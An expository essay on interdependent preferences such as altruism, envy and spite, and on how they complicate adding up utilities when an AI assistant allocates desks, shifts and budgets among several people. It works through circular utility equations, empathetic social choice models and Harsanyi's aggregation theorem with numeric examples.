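# Interdependent preferences and the aggregation of utilities in AI systems that serve several people

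## What are interdependent preferences, and what assumption do they break?

A person has interdependent preferences when what they want depends on what other people get, how satisfied those people are, or what those people want. A parent who would rather go hungry than see a child go hungry has such preferences. So does an employee who is pleased with a raise until a colleague gets a larger one. Economists and philosophers have studied these preferences mostly as altruism, envy and concern for fairness. They make it harder to combine several people's wishes into one decision, because the usual methods assume that each person cares only about their own outcome.

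AI systems increasingly face that task. Suppose Ana and Ben share an office and an AI assistant that assigns desks, arranges shifts and spends a small joint budget. Both are its *principals*, the people or bodies on whose behalf an AI system acts. According to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), developers have built most language-model agents around a single user, so the only question of loyalty is how best to help that user. The exceptions it discusses are services that phone a restaurant or negotiate a bill for a customer, where the agent also deals with a second person who is not its principal.

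The assistant can't just wait for options that all its principals want. That might sometimes work with two people, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as their number grows, and is effectively empty for humanity as a whole. The assistant therefore needs a rule for when its principals disagree. Such rules belong to social choice theory, which List's *Social Choice Theory* defines as the study of procedures that turn individual inputs (votes, preferences, judgments, welfare) into collective outputs.

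The usual input is *utility*, a number that is higher for options the person prefers more. For risky choices, economists use *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. If a good desk has a utility of 10 for Ana and a bad one has a utility of 2, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 6, so she should be indifferent between the toss and a certain desk with a utility of 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if they assigned a utility to each result and maximised its expected value.

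A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns individual utilities into a ranking of options for the group. One such rule adds the utilities. Another ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off. The *Pareto principle* requires only that the collective choice favor one option over another if everyone prefers it. This doesn't rank every pair of options, since people often disagree. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) starts from the observation that a planner facing such conflicts needs a rule for forming a single social preference.

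Adding utilities also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which the Pareto principle does not. Utility numbers have no natural unit, so doubling all of Ben's numbers would not change what Ben wants, but it could change which option has the higher sum. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that more rules become available once we can compare people to some extent, for instance by judging that one person gains more from a change than another does. Suppose, then, that Ana's and Ben's numbers are on a common scale, so that any remaining problem comes from interdependence.

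### The self-sufficiency assumption

*Own benefit*, written $w$, is what an outcome is worth to a person, leaving aside what anyone else gets. *Full utility*, written $U$, is a number representing everything a person prefers, including preferences about other people. The *self-sufficiency assumption* is that each person's utility depends only on that person's own outcome. If it holds, $U$ and $w$ are the same, so nobody has to decide which one to add up across people.

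Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, writes that much of economic analysis rests on the joint assumptions of rationality and individual greed. Interdependent preferences break only the assumption of greed, which economists usually describe as selfish or self-regarding preferences. A donor who gives away half her salary because she prefers the resulting world is maximising her own preferences, so in a loose sense she is "selfish" too. Sobel therefore reserves the word for preferences that do not directly depend on other people's consumption.

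Models often make this assumption by default. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, describes modeling a person's utility over only their own consumption as standard practice. In standard procedures for allocation and matching, participants also report preferences over only their own allocation. If the assistant used such a procedure for the desks, Ana could rank the desks for herself but could not report that she minds Ben having the best one. Mori adds that school choice may already break the separation between one's own outcome and other people's, because a student may rank schools by who else will be there.

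*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values, make the same assumption. They treat the preferences they collect as "asocial", meaning independent of other agents' preferences and of social norms. The paper accepts this assumption for short interactions that can be separated from their social context. It rejects the assumption in general because some social influences, such as a parent's concern for a child, are part of what a person wants.

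### What a preference about someone else can depend on

Ana's preferences can depend on Ben in at least four ways.

She may care about Ben's outcome as judged by her own standards. For example, she may want him to have the ergonomic chair, although he would rather have the old armchair. Economists call such preferences *paternalistic*, and Mori's model allows for them. Mori cites an experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues (2007) in which people preferred to give others a health treatment rather than cash. The concern may cover only one part of the other person's life. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, analyses the case of someone who cares about another person's safety but not about anything else that affects that person's utility.

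Ana may instead care about Ben's utility, in which case she is glad when he gets the armchair simply because he likes it. This is *non-paternalistic* concern, which Mori describes as the more common assumption in economic models. If an assistant had 200 euros to spend on Ben, a paternalistic Ana would want it to buy the ergonomic chair, while a non-paternalistic Ana would want it to ask Ben what he would like.

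People can also care about the gap between their shares. Ana is content with her hours until she sees that Ben's are better. Sobel reviews several models of this sort. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, a person gives positive weight to another's payoff when she is ahead and negative weight when she is behind. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels make utility depend on a person's own payoff and on that payoff as a fraction of everyone's total.

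Finally, Ana may imitate Ben, wanting the window desk because he wants it. Unlike in the other three cases, she need not care what he ends up with. His wanting the desk changes what it is worth to her, so his preferences affect $w_A$, her own benefit, which was supposed to be independent of other people.

Some everyday words cover more than one item on this list. A *caring coefficient* is the weight that one person's utility gives to another's benefit or utility. Altruism is a positive coefficient and spite is a negative one, and either can apply to Ben's outcome or to his utility. Envy, in the sense of being worse off because another person has more, concerns the gap between them. It disappears once Ana has as much as Ben, whereas a spiteful Ana would still want him to have less. Meddling is a paternalistic preference that conflicts with what Ben wants for himself, though it may be well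 meant.

The coefficient can also change. Sobel devotes much of the survey to *reciprocity*, where it rises after kind treatment and falls after unkind treatment. His recurring example is a dismissed executive who sabotages his former employer's files although he gains nothing by it. Anger at being fired would explain both the sabotage and its timing, whereas dislike of his boss's prosperity could explain only the sabotage.

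### Ana, Ben and two plans

Suppose the assistant must choose between two plans for the coming month. Option X gives Ana and Ben a benefit of 6 each. Option Y gives Ana 7 and Ben 10. If each cares only about their own benefit, both prefer Y. The Pareto principle then requires Y, which also has the higher total benefit, 17 compared with 12.

Now let Ana's utility fall as Ben's benefit rises, while Ben remains self-regarding:

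$$U_A = w_A - e \cdot w_B, \qquad U_B = w_B$$

The number $e$ measures how much she minds each unit of benefit that goes to Ben, so her caring coefficient is $-e$. Her full utility is $6 - 6e$ under X and $7 - 10e$ under Y. Moving from X to Y adds one unit for her own benefit and subtracts $4e$ because Ben gains four units. She prefers X when $4e > 1$, or $e > 0.25$.

The two utilities sum to $12 - 6e$ under X and $17 - 10e$ under Y, so X has the higher sum only when $e > 1.25$.

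| $e$ | $U_A$ under X | $U_A$ under Y | Ana prefers | Sum under X | Sum under Y | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | Y | 12 | 17 | Y |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | X | 9 | 12 | Y |
| 1.5 | −3 | −8 | X | 3 | 2 | X |

Strictly speaking, the formula describes spite, because the weight is the same whoever is ahead. It can stand in for envy here because Ben is never behind Ana in either plan. If Ana minds only the gap, and loses $g$ for every unit by which Ben is ahead, her utility is 6 under X and $7 - 3g$ under Y. She then prefers X when $g$ exceeds one third, and the sum of utilities is higher under X when $g$ exceeds five thirds. These thresholds differ from the original formula's, but Ana's preference still changes before the sum's ranking does.

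Rearranging the sum makes it clearer what Ana's feelings do to Ben:

$$U_A + U_B = w_A + (1 - e)\,w_B$$

Each unit of Ben's benefit counts for $1 - e$ in the sum. At $e = 0.5$ his benefit counts half as much as Ana's, at $e = 1$ it counts for nothing, and above that it lowers the sum. So when $e$ is large enough, the sum is higher for X than for Y, even though Ana and Ben each get less for themselves under X.

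In the middle range, for example at $e = 0.5$, the sum still favours Y, but a rule that maximises the utility of whoever is worst off now picks X, because Ana has 3 under X and only 2 under Y. With self-regarding preferences, both rules picked Y. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, notes that the behaviour of alignment methods based on maximising social welfare depends strongly on the welfare function chosen. In Ana and Ben's case, that choice matters only once the calculation includes Ana's feelings about Ben.

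The *ultimatum game* gives a rough idea of how large $e$ might be in practice. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own money should accept any positive offer. Sobel reports that real responders do reject offers, that offers below 20 percent are rare, and that more than half of the proposals in typical experiments give the responder between 40 and 50 percent. A responder with Ana's utility function rejects a share $s$ when $s - e(1 - s) < 0$, that is, when $s < e/(1+e)$. For $e = 0.25$ that cutoff is 20 percent. For $e = 1.25$ it is about 56 percent, so she would reject an even split.

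Coefficients that high are probably unusual, given that proposers rarely offer more than half and that rejections become less frequent as offers rise. So the range between 0.25 and 1.25, where Ana prefers X but the sum is higher under Y, looks more realistic. This is only a sanity check, since it applies a number from strangers splitting money to colleagues sharing an office. Sobel also considers the constant-spite model unsatisfactory even for the laboratory. A spiteful person wouldn't give to charity or share money with someone who has no power to refuse. A weight whose sign depends on who is ahead fits such generosity better.

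### Which preferences go into the sum?

Without the self-sufficiency assumption, "add up what Ana and Ben want" is an incomplete instruction. The assistant could add own benefits and choose Y regardless of how Ana feels about Ben, or it could add full utilities, which makes Ben's weight depend on how much Ana resents him. Any system that serves several people therefore needs a rule for which of each person's preferences to add up.

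The same arithmetic applies to kindness as to envy. Give Ana a caring coefficient of +0.5, and let the assistant assign a single parking space that is worth 10 to her and 8 to Ben. If the assistant counts only each person's own benefit, Ana gets the space, but if it adds up their full utilities, Ben gets it, because his benefit of 8 also adds 4 to Ana's utility, for a total of 12. Even with her concern for Ben included, Ana would rather have the space herself (10 against 4), and she loses it because she is kind. Someone who wants to exclude envy but keep altruism needs a reason for treating them differently, and has to accept results like this one.

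The assistant can't avoid the choice by asking people, either, because their answers depend on the question. If $e$ is 0.5, Ana's honest answer is X when the assistant asks which plan she prefers, but Y when it asks which plan gives her more, leaving Ben out of it. Tan and colleagues distinguish *welfare preferences*, which are self-regarding, from *all-things-considered preferences*, which include social and moral concerns, and both from *elicited preferences*, which are whatever a particular technique collects. In their view, John Harsanyi's theorem, the standard technical argument for adding utilities, applies most intuitively to welfare preferences.

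## Do utilities that depend on each other have definite values?

The assistant can add up full utilities only if each person has a definite one. In the example so far, both people did, because Ben cared only about himself and his utility was 6 or 10. Now suppose that Ana and Ben each respond to how satisfied the other is. Ana's utility depends on Ben's, which depends on Ana's, so the assistant can't work out either number first.

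### Solving the circle

Let $a$ be Ana's caring coefficient for Ben's utility and $b$ Ben's coefficient for hers:

$$U_A = w_A + a\,U_B, \qquad U_B = w_B + b\,U_A$$

Substituting each equation into the other gives

$$U_A = \frac{w_A + a\,w_B}{1 - ab}, \qquad U_B = \frac{w_B + b\,w_A}{1 - ab}$$

If Ana and Ben envy each other, with both coefficients at −0.5, then $ab$ is 0.25 and the formula divides by 0.75. Under option X, where each has a benefit of 6, both utilities are $(6 - 3)/0.75 = 4$. Under option Y, where Ana's benefit is 7 and Ben's is 10, their utilities are about 2.67 and 8.67. So Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y, and the sum of their utilities is higher under Y, at 11.33 compared with 8.

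For a group of any size, the equations fit on one line:

$$U = w + C \cdot U$$

Here $U$ is the list of everyone's full utilities and $w$ is the list of their own benefits. $C$ is a matrix, or table, with one row and one column per person. The entry in Ana's row and Ben's column is Ana's caring coefficient for Ben, and the diagonal entries are zero. The product $C \cdot U$ is a list in which Ana's entry is the sum of everyone's utilities, each multiplied by the matching coefficient in her row.

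If $C$ were a single number $c$, the equation $u = w + cu$ would have the solution $u = w/(1-c)$. The general solution has the same form:

$$U = (I - C)^{-1} w$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it acts like the number 1 in multiplication. The exponent −1 denotes the inverse, and multiplying by the inverse is the matrix version of dividing.

The inverse also equals the endless sum $I + C + C^2 + C^3 + \dots$, as long as the terms die away. Multiplied by $w$, the first term is everyone's own benefit, the next is their reaction to each other's benefits, and the one after that is their reaction to those reactions. For option Y the running totals are:

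| Rounds of reaction included | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 2.94 | 8.75 |
| All | 2.67 | 8.67 |

The numbers overshoot and then move back because envy of an envious person partly cancels out. Ben's success bothers Ana, but it bothers her less once she considers that he is unhappy about hers.

### When the feedback doesn't settle

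The formula fails when $ab = 1$. If Ana and Ben each count the other's utility at full strength ($a = b = 1$), then under X Ana's utility is 6 plus Ben's and Ben's is 6 plus Ana's. Ana's utility would have to equal itself plus 12, which is impossible. Full-strength mutual envy ($a = b = -1$) also gives $ab = 1$. Under Y there is again no solution, and under X there are infinitely many, since any two utilities that sum to 6 satisfy both equations.

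A product above 1 is more misleading, because the equations still give an answer. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) discusses an example, drawn from David Pearce and Ted Bergstrom, in which two people each give the other's utility a weight of 2. With those weights, Ana and Ben have utilities of −6 each under X, and of −9 and −8 under Y. Both are worse off under Y, even though it gives both of them more, because $1 - ab$ is −3, which reverses the signs. Pearce objected that no plausible process leads to this answer. If Ana loses one unit of benefit, her utility should fall by 1, which lowers Ben's by 2, which lowers hers by another 4, and so on without limit, but under the formula both utilities rise.

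In general, the echoes die away exactly when every eigenvalue of $C$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain lists of numbers while keeping their proportions, so under this condition repeated multiplication by $C$ shrinks any list towards zero. For Ana and Ben, the condition is that $ab$ lies between −1 and 1. If $ab$ is below −1, there is still a unique answer with no flipped signs, but the reactions that are supposed to produce it grow with every round.

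A simpler test is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Ignoring signs, each person's coefficients for everyone else must sum to less than 1, so that other people's utilities together count for less than the person's own benefit. If the coefficients pass, the matrix $I - C$ has a *dominant diagonal*. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) uses the theory of such matrices to study when interdependent utilities induce unique utilities over allocations. He also identifies which changes to the utility functions leave everyone's preferences over allocations intact, such as a change of units. If the assistant doubles all of Ben's utility numbers, $a$ halves and $b$ doubles, but their product stays the same. We therefore can't tell whether a coefficient of 3 is a problem without knowing its units and the other coefficient.

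Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many people, which matters when each generation cares about the next. If every generation weights the next generation's utility at 0.5, the first generation's utility is $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 + 0.25\,w_3 + \dots$, which stays finite as long as benefits stay bounded, but with a weight of 1 the sum generally doesn't. *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) points out that the same model fits one individual whose utility in each period depends on how well off he is in other periods.

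Large groups reach the limit even when people care only a little about each other. In an office of eleven where everyone gives each of ten colleagues a weight of 0.1, the coefficients in each row sum to 1 and the system has no unique solution. At a weight of 0.09 the solution is unique, but total utility is ten times total benefit. I would treat such results as a reason to doubt the model or the estimated coefficients, since a rounding error in a survey could produce or remove them.

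Another way to stop utilities from growing without limit is to bound them above and below, but a bounded system may have several solutions. Ray and Vohra give an example from Vásquez and Weretka in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, and the equations don't determine whether the couple are happy or unhappy. An assistant that compares plans by their utilities would need some further reason to assume the happy solution.

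### The weights hidden in the sum

When the utilities do have definite values, the assistant can add them:

$$U_A + U_B = \frac{(1+b)\,w_A + (1+a)\,w_B}{1 - ab}$$

Total utility is a weighted sum of people's own benefits. In a larger group, the weight on a person's benefit is the sum of that person's column in $(I - C)^{-1}$, which is the total effect of one more unit of her benefit on everyone's utility, including her own. Her weight is higher if others care about her and lower if they envy her.

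| Ana's coefficient for Ben | Ben's coefficient for Ana | Weight on Ana's benefit | Weight on Ben's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 |

In the fourth row, Ana is envious and Ben is kind, and her benefit counts three times as much as his. If a parking space is worth 4 to her and 10 to him, the sum of utilities is higher if she gets it (4.8) than if he does (4).

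The fifth row becomes a problem when a third person, Cara, joins the office. She doesn't care about Ana or Ben, and they don't care about her, so her benefit has a weight of 1 and each of theirs counts twice as much in any conflict with her. With mutual coefficients of 0.9, each of theirs would count ten times as much as hers.

In the last row Ana's strong resentment again makes Ben's weight negative, but a larger group can produce a negative weight without any strong feelings. Suppose ten colleagues each have a coefficient of −0.15 for Ben and no other feelings about anyone. Each row of $C$ passes the dominant-diagonal test, but Ben's weight is $1 - 10 \times 0.15 = -0.5$. A system can therefore have definite utilities and still count someone's benefit as a harm, because the test limits how much each person feels about others (the rows of $C$), while a person's weight depends on how much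 others feel about them (the columns).

Ray and Vohra run into this boundary in an appendix, where they compare people's own choices with the choices of a planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities. As long as a person's implied weight isn't zero, the planner's optimum has that person at a point where small changes in her own action no longer affect her utility directly. If the weight reaches zero, the planner may have to stop her from making the choice that is best for her. (Whether the weights are fair is a separate question, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle by itself.)

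### Empathetic social choice

Computer scientists have turned these equations into a procedure for group decisions. In *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014) consider a group that must pick one option, such as a film or a restaurant. Each person divides a total weight of 1 between her own *intrinsic* preference and the satisfaction of the people she is connected to. In the *local* model, she cares about the others' intrinsic preferences. In the *global* model, she cares about their full utility, which includes their concern for their own connections.

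The model assumes that each person's weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and that everyone puts some weight on her own preference. The weights on other people therefore sum to less than 1, which guarantees a unique solution. Because each person's weights sum to 1, the implied weights also add up to the number of people, so Ana and Ben couldn't double their joint influence by being fond of each other. But without negative weights, the model can't represent envy or spite, as Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson acknowledge in the longer version of their paper, *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (2019).

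Both papers use an example with four people and three options. A first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0.

| Person | Ranking | Weight without empathy | Local weight | Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | a, c, b | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 | b, a, c | 1 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | c, b, a | 1 | 1.40 | 2.36 |

Option a wins without empathy, b wins in the local model, and c wins in the global model. Person 4 dominates the global model because person 2 puts a weight of 0.7 on person 3, who puts 0.6 on person 4, who puts 0.8 on her own preference. The local model stops after one link, so person 3 keeps all the weight that person 2 gives him, while in the global model most of that weight passes to others.

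Voters report only their own preferences, which people they care about, and how much, and the system computes the weights. The algorithm for the global model computes how people's satisfaction affects one another's in rounds, discarding options that can no longer win. The authors interpret the rounds as people repeatedly observing their friends' satisfaction and updating their own. In one run with 1,000 people and five options, the algorithm took 24 rounds and less than two milliseconds.

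Salehi-Abari and Boutilier also simulated how often a system that ignores empathy would choose wrongly. They generated networks of 1,000 people who each put a quarter of their weight on their own preference, and gave each person a random ranking of five options. Ignoring empathy led to a different choice in 58 percent of cases when the local model was true and in 51 percent when the global model was. With rankings from real ballots in the Dublin West constituency in 2002, the figures were 46 and 39 percent. The local and global models disagreed much less often, in 12 percent of cases with random rankings and 9 percent with the Dublin rankings.

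I would not read these figures as estimates of how often real groups choose wrongly. The researchers chose the networks and the degree of empathy, and placing three quarters of one's weight on other people is a lot. When they raised the weight on one's own preference to 0.75, ignoring global empathy changed the choice in 29 percent of the random cases. Random rankings produce many near-ties, so a different choice often reduced welfare only slightly. The average loss was below 3 percent of total welfare, although it was 22 to 29 percent of the gap between the best and worst options.

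### Caring about utilities or about outcomes

The circularity arises only if people care about each other's utility. If Ana and Ben care about each other's benefit instead, then $U = w + C \cdot w$. The right-hand side has no unknowns, so their utilities have definite values however large the coefficients are.

Robert Pollak's 1976 model of interdependent preferences also avoids circularity, because a person's demand for goods depends on what other people consumed in the previous period, which is already fixed. The feedback between people then plays out over time, and the question becomes whether consumption eventually settles.

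For two people, it makes little difference which version is right. Ana's utility is $(w_A + a\,w_B)/(1 - ab)$ in the circular version and $w_A + a\,w_B$ in the direct version. As long as $ab$ is below 1, her ranking of plans is the same in both, as are Ben's ranking and the ranking by the sum of their utilities. The assistant therefore can't tell from Ana's choices between plans whether she cares about Ben's benefit or his utility. Something similar holds more generally. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill’s Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, distinguishes people's subjective preferences from their objective interests. Ray and Vohra point out that his proof includes conditions under which a utility that weights everybody's interests can also be written as one's own interest plus weighted utilities of the others.

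The difference starts to matter with three people. Suppose Ana has a coefficient of 0.5 for Ben, Ben has one of 0.5 for Cara, and there are no other feelings. If Ana cares about Ben's benefit, nothing that happens to Cara affects her. If she cares about his utility, each unit Cara gains is worth 0.25 to her. If Ben instead envies Cara, with a coefficient of −0.5, Ana loses 0.25 for each unit Cara gains. She has nothing against Cara, but she cares about Ben's utility, and Cara's gain lowers it.

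This can mislead anyone who estimates the coefficients. An assistant that watches Ana's choices in the friendly case would find that she trades off Cara's benefit at 0.25. If it enters that number in $C$ as a direct concern and then solves the circle, it counts the path through Ben twice and gets 0.5.

Which version describes real people probably depends on the feeling involved. Ray and Vohra suggest that we may envy or admire other people's economic position regardless of how much satisfaction it gives them. They also cite Vásquez and Weretka's view that utility-based concern captures emotional contagion. Envying a colleague's salary seems to me a typical case of the first, and being affected by a spouse's bad mood a typical case of the second.

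Ray and Vohra's own theorem applies only when people's actions affect others solely through utilities, so each person's utility depends on her own action and on the others' utilities. For every combination of actions, the utilities must stay bounded and have a unique solution, even if we fix some people's utilities and solve for the rest. Each person's utility must also vary continuously with the others'. Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination of actions would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The result holds for love, hate and any mixture of the two.

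They offer an intuition for the case in which everything varies smoothly. In equilibrium, Ana's action maximizes her own utility, so a small change in it leaves her utility almost unchanged. Since Ben responds only to her utility, his barely changes either. So she isn't harming him in a way that she ignores. The full proof doesn't rely on smoothness.

The theorem fails without its conditions. Ray and Vohra describe two men who enjoy whiskey but hate each other with a coefficient of −2. When the equations are solved, each man's utility falls when he drinks more and rises when his enemy does, so in equilibrium neither drinks, although both would have higher utility if both drank. The prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, also has an inefficient equilibrium. It can be written as though the players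 affected each other only through their utilities, but every continuous way of doing so violates the requirement that utilities be bounded and unique.

An assistant that divides scarce things can't rely on the theorem either, because when Ana takes the parking space, Ben loses it whatever she feels. Ray and Vohra note that when everyone's concern for others is positive, their model has one outcome that is best for everybody. They contrast this with dividing a fixed supply, where trade-offs can remain even with universal love. They refer to Bergstrom's puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, where Romeo and Juliet love both spaghetti and each other. If Ana and Ben have coefficients of 0.5, a plate of spaghetti worth 10 to whoever eats it adds 13.3 to the eater's utility and 6.7 to the other's, so each would still rather eat it.

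## Does Harsanyi's theorem still justify adding up utilities?

So far the assistant has added up utilities because addition is simple. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives a reason to add them rather than combine them in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for their view but took the adding for granted.

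The theorem assumes that each person's preferences among gambles, and the group's, satisfy the four conditions behind expected utility. The ranking must cover every pair of gambles (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third gamble into each of two gambles must not change which of the two is better (independence). If one gamble is better than a second, which is better than a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst must be better than the middle one, and some other mixture must be worse (continuity).

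The remaining premise is the Pareto principle, applied to gambles as well as to sure outcomes. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group must rank it at least as high, and if someone also finds it strictly better, the group must rank it strictly higher.

It follows that the group ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For Ana and Ben:

$$S = k_A U_A + k_B U_B$$

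Here $S$ is the group's utility, and the weights $k_A$ and $k_B$ are positive. Harsanyi's original proof used a weaker Pareto principle that covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, so it allows zero or negative weights.

### Why the utilities add

Suppose for now that Ana and Ben care only about their own outcomes. We scale each person's utility from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Ana's current desk gives her a utility of 0.6, and Ben's current shift gives him 0.5. Let $S(0.6, 0.5)$ be the group's utility when both keep what they have, and let $S(0, 0) = 0$.

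Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads means that both keep what they have and tails means that both get their worst outcome. In the second, heads means that Ana keeps her desk while Ben gets his worst shift, and tails means the reverse. Either way, Ana has an even chance of keeping her desk, so she is indifferent between the two tosses. So is Ben. By the Pareto principle the group must be indifferent too, and since the group also maximises expected utility:

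$$\tfrac12 S(0.6, 0.5) + \tfrac12 S(0,0) = \tfrac12 S(0.6, 0) + \tfrac12 S(0, 0.5)$$

So $S(0.6, 0.5)$ equals $S(0.6, 0) + S(0, 0.5)$. The group's utility splits into a part for Ana and a part for Ben.

A utility of 0.6 means Ana is indifferent between her current desk and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best desk and a 40 percent chance of the worst. If Ben gets his worst shift either way, he is indifferent too, so the group must value the desk and the gamble equally. Therefore $S(0.6, 0) = 0.6 \times S(1, 0)$. The same reasoning for Ben gives $S(0, 0.5) = 0.5 \times S(0, 1)$. Calling $S(1, 0)$ and $S(0, 1)$ the weights gives the formula above.

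Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give this proof using apples and strawberries. They stress that the additive form comes mainly from the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities, so one need not assume that welfare can be added.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. $S(1,0)$ is how good the group considers it for Ana to get her best outcome while Ben gets his worst, and the premises don't fix its value. They also don't imply that utility measures well-being, which is the basis of a well-known objection by Amartya Sen. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the sum of utilities is higher when two people have 5 units of well-being each than when one has 10 and the other has none, although total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that the theorem needs a further premise before it supports utilitarianism. They think it remains significant because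 it implies that the attitude to inequality of a group of self-regarding people comes from their attitude to risk in their own lives. A person with the square-root utility, for example, would also rather have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing.

### Dropping the selfish preferences

Ana was indifferent between the two coin tosses only because she didn't care about Ben. Suppose the good result gives each of them a benefit of 6 and the bad result gives 0, and that Ana loses half a unit of utility for every unit by which Ben is ahead of her. In the first toss they always end up equal, so her expected utility is 3. In the second, she is equally likely to get 6 or to end up six units behind Ben, which has a utility of −3, so her expected utility is 1.5. If Ben feels the same way, both prefer the first toss. A rule that adds up each person's own benefit scores the two tosses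 equally and therefore violates the Pareto principle.

The theorem still holds for their full utilities, because a more general argument doesn't rely on these particular coin tosses or on what the preferences are about. Each person's full utility for a gamble is the average of their full utilities for its outcomes, weighted by probability. The group's utility averages in the same way, because the group also satisfies the expected-utility conditions. The Pareto principle makes the group's utility depend only on the members' utilities. Suppose one plan gives Ana and Ben full utilities of 2 and 10, and another gives them 6 and 4. A coin toss between the plans gives them expected utilities of 4 and 7. The group's utility for any third plan that gives them 4 and 7 for certain must then be exactly halfway between its utilities for the first two. The same holds for every other mixture, so the graph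 of the group's utility is a plane, and the formula for a plane is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's own proof did rely on a further, unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, since ethical theory can discuss merely possible situations. But when people care about each other, their utilities may not combine freely even if their outcomes do. If Ana has a caring coefficient of +0.5 for Ben's benefit, she reaches her highest utility only when he does well, so no plan can give Ana her highest utility and Ben his lowest.

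Harsanyi's theorem still formally justifies adding up utilities when people care about one another. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves the theorem without assuming that people are selfish, an assumption it calls rather restrictive. Mori notes that more recent versions use the strict form of the Pareto principle to derive a positive weighted sum of people's utilities, including their concern for others.

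The 1986 paper is much less positive about the theorem. It argues that the theorem is of limited use in defending average utilitarianism or comparing different people's utilities, at least if either is to have any distinctive content. Adding full utilities may not have such content. If everyone in the office believes that equal shares matter more than large ones, then equal shares have the higher sum of full utilities. If everyone believes that the assistant should respect seniority, the sum favours seniority. A utilitarian who adds *benefits* disagrees with egalitarians and traditionalists about something, but adding full utilities can support either view, depending on who is in the group.

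Comparisons between people suffer in a similar way. Suppose that Ana and Ben each care about the other's benefit exactly as much as their own. Their full utilities are then both $w_A + w_B$, and weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 3 and 1, or even 3 and −1. We can learn nothing from the group's ranking about whose utility counts for more. (Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons even in the ordinary case. John Broome thought that it presupposes them and Richard Jeffrey that one can derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a more recent view that it does neither.)

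Interdependence can also make the group's choice depend on the weights. If Ana and Ben care only about themselves, option Y beats option X for any positive weights, since both of them gain. With $e = 0.5$, Ana's utility is 3 under X and 2 under Y, while Ben's is 6 under X and 10 under Y. The group should then choose X if Ana's weight is more than four times Ben's and Y if it is less, and both choices satisfy every premise of the theorem.

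*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* adds further axioms to fix the weights, and arrives at two ways of rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. One uses each person's best and worst available options. If only X and Y are available, X scores 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and Y scores the reverse, so they tie. The other uses each person's best and worst options among all those possible in the setting. Suppose these include every combination of benefits from 0 to 10. Ben's utility then has a range of 10. Ana's runs from −5, when he has everything and she has nothing, to 10, so her range is 15. Her preference for X counts for 1/15 and his for Y counts for 4/10, so Y wins easily.

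Without envy, Ana's range would also be 10. Envy reduces her influence under this method, because each unit of her own benefit counts for 1/15 instead of 1/10. Kindness would also widen her range and so reduce her influence. Mori points out more generally that rescaling lets a person's concern for others affect how the group compares improvements for different people.

### Counting a benefit more than once

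Suppose the office can pay for one afternoon with a technician. The afternoon would be worth 5 to Ben and 7 to Cara. Ana and two other colleagues each have a caring coefficient of 0.3 for Ben's benefit, and nobody has any particular feelings about Cara. If the assistant adds full utilities with equal weights, helping Ben scores

$$5 + 3 \times 0.3 \times 5 = 9.5$$

and helping Cara scores 7. Ben gets the technician, although Cara would benefit more. To win, she would need a benefit of more than 9.5, because the assistant counts his once for him and then another 0.9 times for his friends.

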